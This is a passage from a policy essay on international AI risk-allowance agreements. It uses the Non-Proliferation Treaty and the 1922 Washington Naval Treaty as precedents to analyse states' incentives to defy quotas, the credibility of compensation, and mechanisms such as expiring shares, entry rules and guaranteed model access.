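In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at the same time. Policy can influence two of them, so governments can prevent failure by blocking either one. But a regime can weaken while its rules stay the same, which makes it dangerous to judge an AI allowance by how well it works in its first year.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an excluded state values a capability at 100. It expects a penalty worth 40 if it defies the agreement, and it would lose membership benefits worth 20. Defiance pays once the cost of the capability falls below

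$$100 - 40 - 20 = 40$$

If the capability costs 320 today and the cost halves every year, it reaches 40 in three years. Doubling the benefits of membership to 40 lowers the threshold to 20, which the cost would reach one year later. Export controls that doubled the starting cost to 640 would also add just one year. If the cost instead fell by two-thirds every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for computing needs, it would reach 40 in less than two years.

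Although small benefits only delay defiance a little, large enough benefits can prevent it. If the benefits are worth 60, they and the penalty together equal the whole value of the capability, so defiance never brings a net gain, however easy it becomes.

The penalty matters just as much, and it depends on the incumbents. After India's nuclear trade exemption, a large country might reasonably expect any punishment over AI to fade. Falling costs would also make enforcement harder for the incumbents, because they would have to coerce more states.

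In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND says that no emerging power has the chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow, which suggests that defiance may not be getting easier.

Chorev and Sytsma can both be right, because the cost of being at the frontier is rising while the cost of any particular capability is falling. Brazil could be further behind the United States in 2030 than it is today and still have a more dangerous model than anyone has now. A risk budget depends on how dangerous Brazil's model is, so the wider gap would matter little.

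The excluded states also have less to fear from one another than in the nuclear case. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude bomb changes its position in the world. AI's value rises gradually with performance. A government might therefore worry less about a neighbour with a slightly better model and feel less pressure to defy its own allowance. But its neighbours' restraint, which was probably the main reason most states joined the NPT, would also be worth less to it. The gradual rise in value also makes cheating easier to hide, since a state can exceed its allowance by a tenth without doing anything as visible as a nuclear test.

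Sytsma's answer is to use the time that controls provide to put other safeguards in place. Models may become impossible to contain, but some of the things needed to turn a model into a weapon will remain scarce. Governments could monitor laboratory supplies for making pathogens, for example, or repair software flaws that an AI system might exploit. Even if these measures didn't prevent defiance, they would reduce the harm from it.

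### Compensation after the June cut-off

The NPT offered its members help with nuclear energy. An AI agreement could offer access to the leaders' models, which many governments would value more. But they would have to believe the access would last, and in June 2026 the United States gave them a reason to doubt it.

Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* reports that Washington's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, even researchers at American laboratories. The government has since reversed its ban on Fable 5, but Lawfare says the lost trust will be hard to repair. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI laboratory, now advertises a model that offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they can control their own fate.

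A promise to serve countries such as Kenya or Indonesia would also be hard to keep in practice. A software company can sell another thousand licences at almost no extra cost, but Leicht points out that every new user of a frontier model needs computing power. The supplier has to take that power from someone else, and American customers are already waiting for it. Amazon, which runs one of the biggest cloud businesses, says it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next.

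However, American companies want foreign customers, and The American Conservative warns that blocking legitimate buyers would send them to competitors. This commercial interest is a stronger motive for keeping a promise than the nuclear powers ever had for funding radiotherapy machines. But it supports sales at a market price, which poor countries may not be able to pay, and it didn't stop the June restrictions.

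Weak compensation might still be enough. Most states stayed in the NPT even though the IAEA's help was modest, because they valued their neighbours' restraint. If states have less reason to value their neighbours' restraint on AI, they would need stronger compensation to stay in a similar agreement.

### The naval ratios of 1922

The NPT gave five states an exclusive status and set no quotas, so the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is a closer precedent for a rule that gives everyone something and the leaders more. It limited the total weight of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in each of five navies.

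| Navy | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18% |
| France | 175,000 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% |

Unlike the NPT's privileged states, the leaders made large, visible concessions. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. Britain, which had long insisted on having the strongest navy, accepted equality with a country that could afford to outbuild it.

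Japan wanted 70 percent of the American total, partly because its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be $10/7 \approx 1.43$ times as large as Japan's, just short of that ratio, but at 60 percent it would be $10/6 \approx 1.67$ times as large. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if pressed. Japan did accept it, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at several Pacific bases, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

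The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, after demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for all five, whereas the NPT still binds the remaining states if one leaves.

The unequal ratio alone cannot explain why Japan left the treaty when it did, because the ratio for capital ships had not changed since 1922. Many Japanese officers did resent the ratio as a national humiliation, and the demand for equality suggests that status mattered to them, since their war plans had required only 70 percent.

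One explanation is Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, so it was becoming less willing to accept limits of any kind. Another is American shipbuilding. The United States had not built up to its treaty limits in the 1920s, which left Japan's navy stronger relative to the American one than the ratio implied, but in March 1934 Congress authorized a navy of full treaty size.

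The historian Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) concentrates on a feud inside the Japanese navy between officers who supported the treaties and those who opposed them. In 1930 another treaty extended the limits to smaller warships, and opponents accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of overriding the navy. A nationalist shot him that November. Over the next few years, opponents forced many pro-treaty officers out of senior posts.

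These explanations fit together fairly well. The ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance the public could understand, and events in Asia and America helped them win. An AI quota could be vulnerable in the same way. A government that accepted a small allowance when it was weak might later lose power to rivals who called the allowance a humiliation, even if the quota still served the country's interests.

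The naval treaty had probably served Japan's interests, because it restrained the United States more than Japan. In 1940, with the limits gone, Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70 percent, and Japan could not keep up.

China might benefit from a cap for a similar reason. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so equal risk allowances would give China a parity it doesn't have today. This makes it harder to see why the United States would accept them. In 1922 Britain, which had the leading navy, agreed to parity with the United States, which could outbuild it. But in AI the United States is both the leader and the country best able to outbuild the others.

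The naval powers also competed in what the treaty didn't limit. When it limited battleships, they put money into heavy cruisers just under the 10,000-ton threshold, and governments needed another treaty to limit those. AI companies would have the same incentive to find methods that the inspectors didn't count.

### What would the incumbents have to give up?

Gibbons and Herzog name four essential elements of the nuclear regime: wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness. The NPT's cut-off date is not adaptable. An AI agreement could be more flexible, although the incumbents would have to give something up for each improvement.

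An expiry date would give the other members regular leverage, which the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up in 1995. But it would also give governments a natural moment to leave, and the RAND game suggests they would be tempted to cheat as the expiry date approached. It would be safer to keep the ceiling on total risk permanent and let only the shares expire.

A lot would then depend on what happened if the members couldn't agree on new shares. If the old shares continued, the incumbents could keep their advantage by waiting. If the budget were divided by population, the United States would fall from 45 chances in a million to about 4, and China from 45 to 17. Both would have to bargain seriously, so they would probably resist such a clause. A milder default, such as moving a tenth of the way towards equal shares per person, might be easier to accept.

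An entry rule would let newcomers earn a larger allowance. Haydn Belfield of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind has proposed a similar rule, according to the Foreign Affairs article. Under his proposal, only states with strong enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips, so good conduct would matter more than an early start. Today's leaders would lose their exclusive status and, if the total budget were fixed, part of their shares.

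The incumbents would also have to let someone else judge the applicants. China alone can keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a newcomer would gain little from an entry rule that the incumbents controlled in the same way. A fair rule would have to apply to the incumbents too, and either of them might fail it.

Falling shares would turn the vague promise of Article VI into a schedule. If each incumbent's allowance shrank by 10 percent a year, then after ten years it would have

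$$45 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 15.7$$

chances in a million, which would leave almost 69 for everyone else. This need not slow the incumbents down. If they made each unit of their work 10 percent less risky every year, they could do as much as before. Those that failed to improve would have to cut back. The main cost to the incumbents is that they would bear the consequences if safety research disappointed them, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states could blame political conditions and keep their weapons.

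The schedule of reductions would have to run automatically, so that stopping it required everyone's agreement. If each reduction needed new consent, the incumbents could refuse, much as the nuclear-weapon states abandoned several of the promises they made in 2000.

Guaranteed access would do the most to change an excluded state's calculation. Take the same state, which values its own capability at 100, and suppose that the agreement gave it access to the incumbents' models worth 50, as long as it complied. Staying in would bring

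$$20 + 50 = 70$$

After the penalty, the state could gain at most 60 by defying the agreement, even if the capability cost nothing. It would then have no reason to do so, assuming it believed the promise.

The leading powers could make the promise believable by placing the models in data centres abroad, under rules that no single government could override. This would use scarce computing power and make the models easier to steal or distil. The US government could also no longer cut off access, as it did in June 2026. Some uses would need to remain closed to everyone, because otherwise one member could use a model to find flaws in another's power grid.

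Charging too much for access, or attaching too many conditions, could defeat the purpose. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users move between channels that governments can monitor and channels that they can't. Policies that change the relative cost of these channels can steer users towards the monitored ones, but they can also speed up uncontrolled spread. Open models are perhaps six months behind the frontier, so a government that found the official offer too expensive or intrusive could soon turn to one of them instead.
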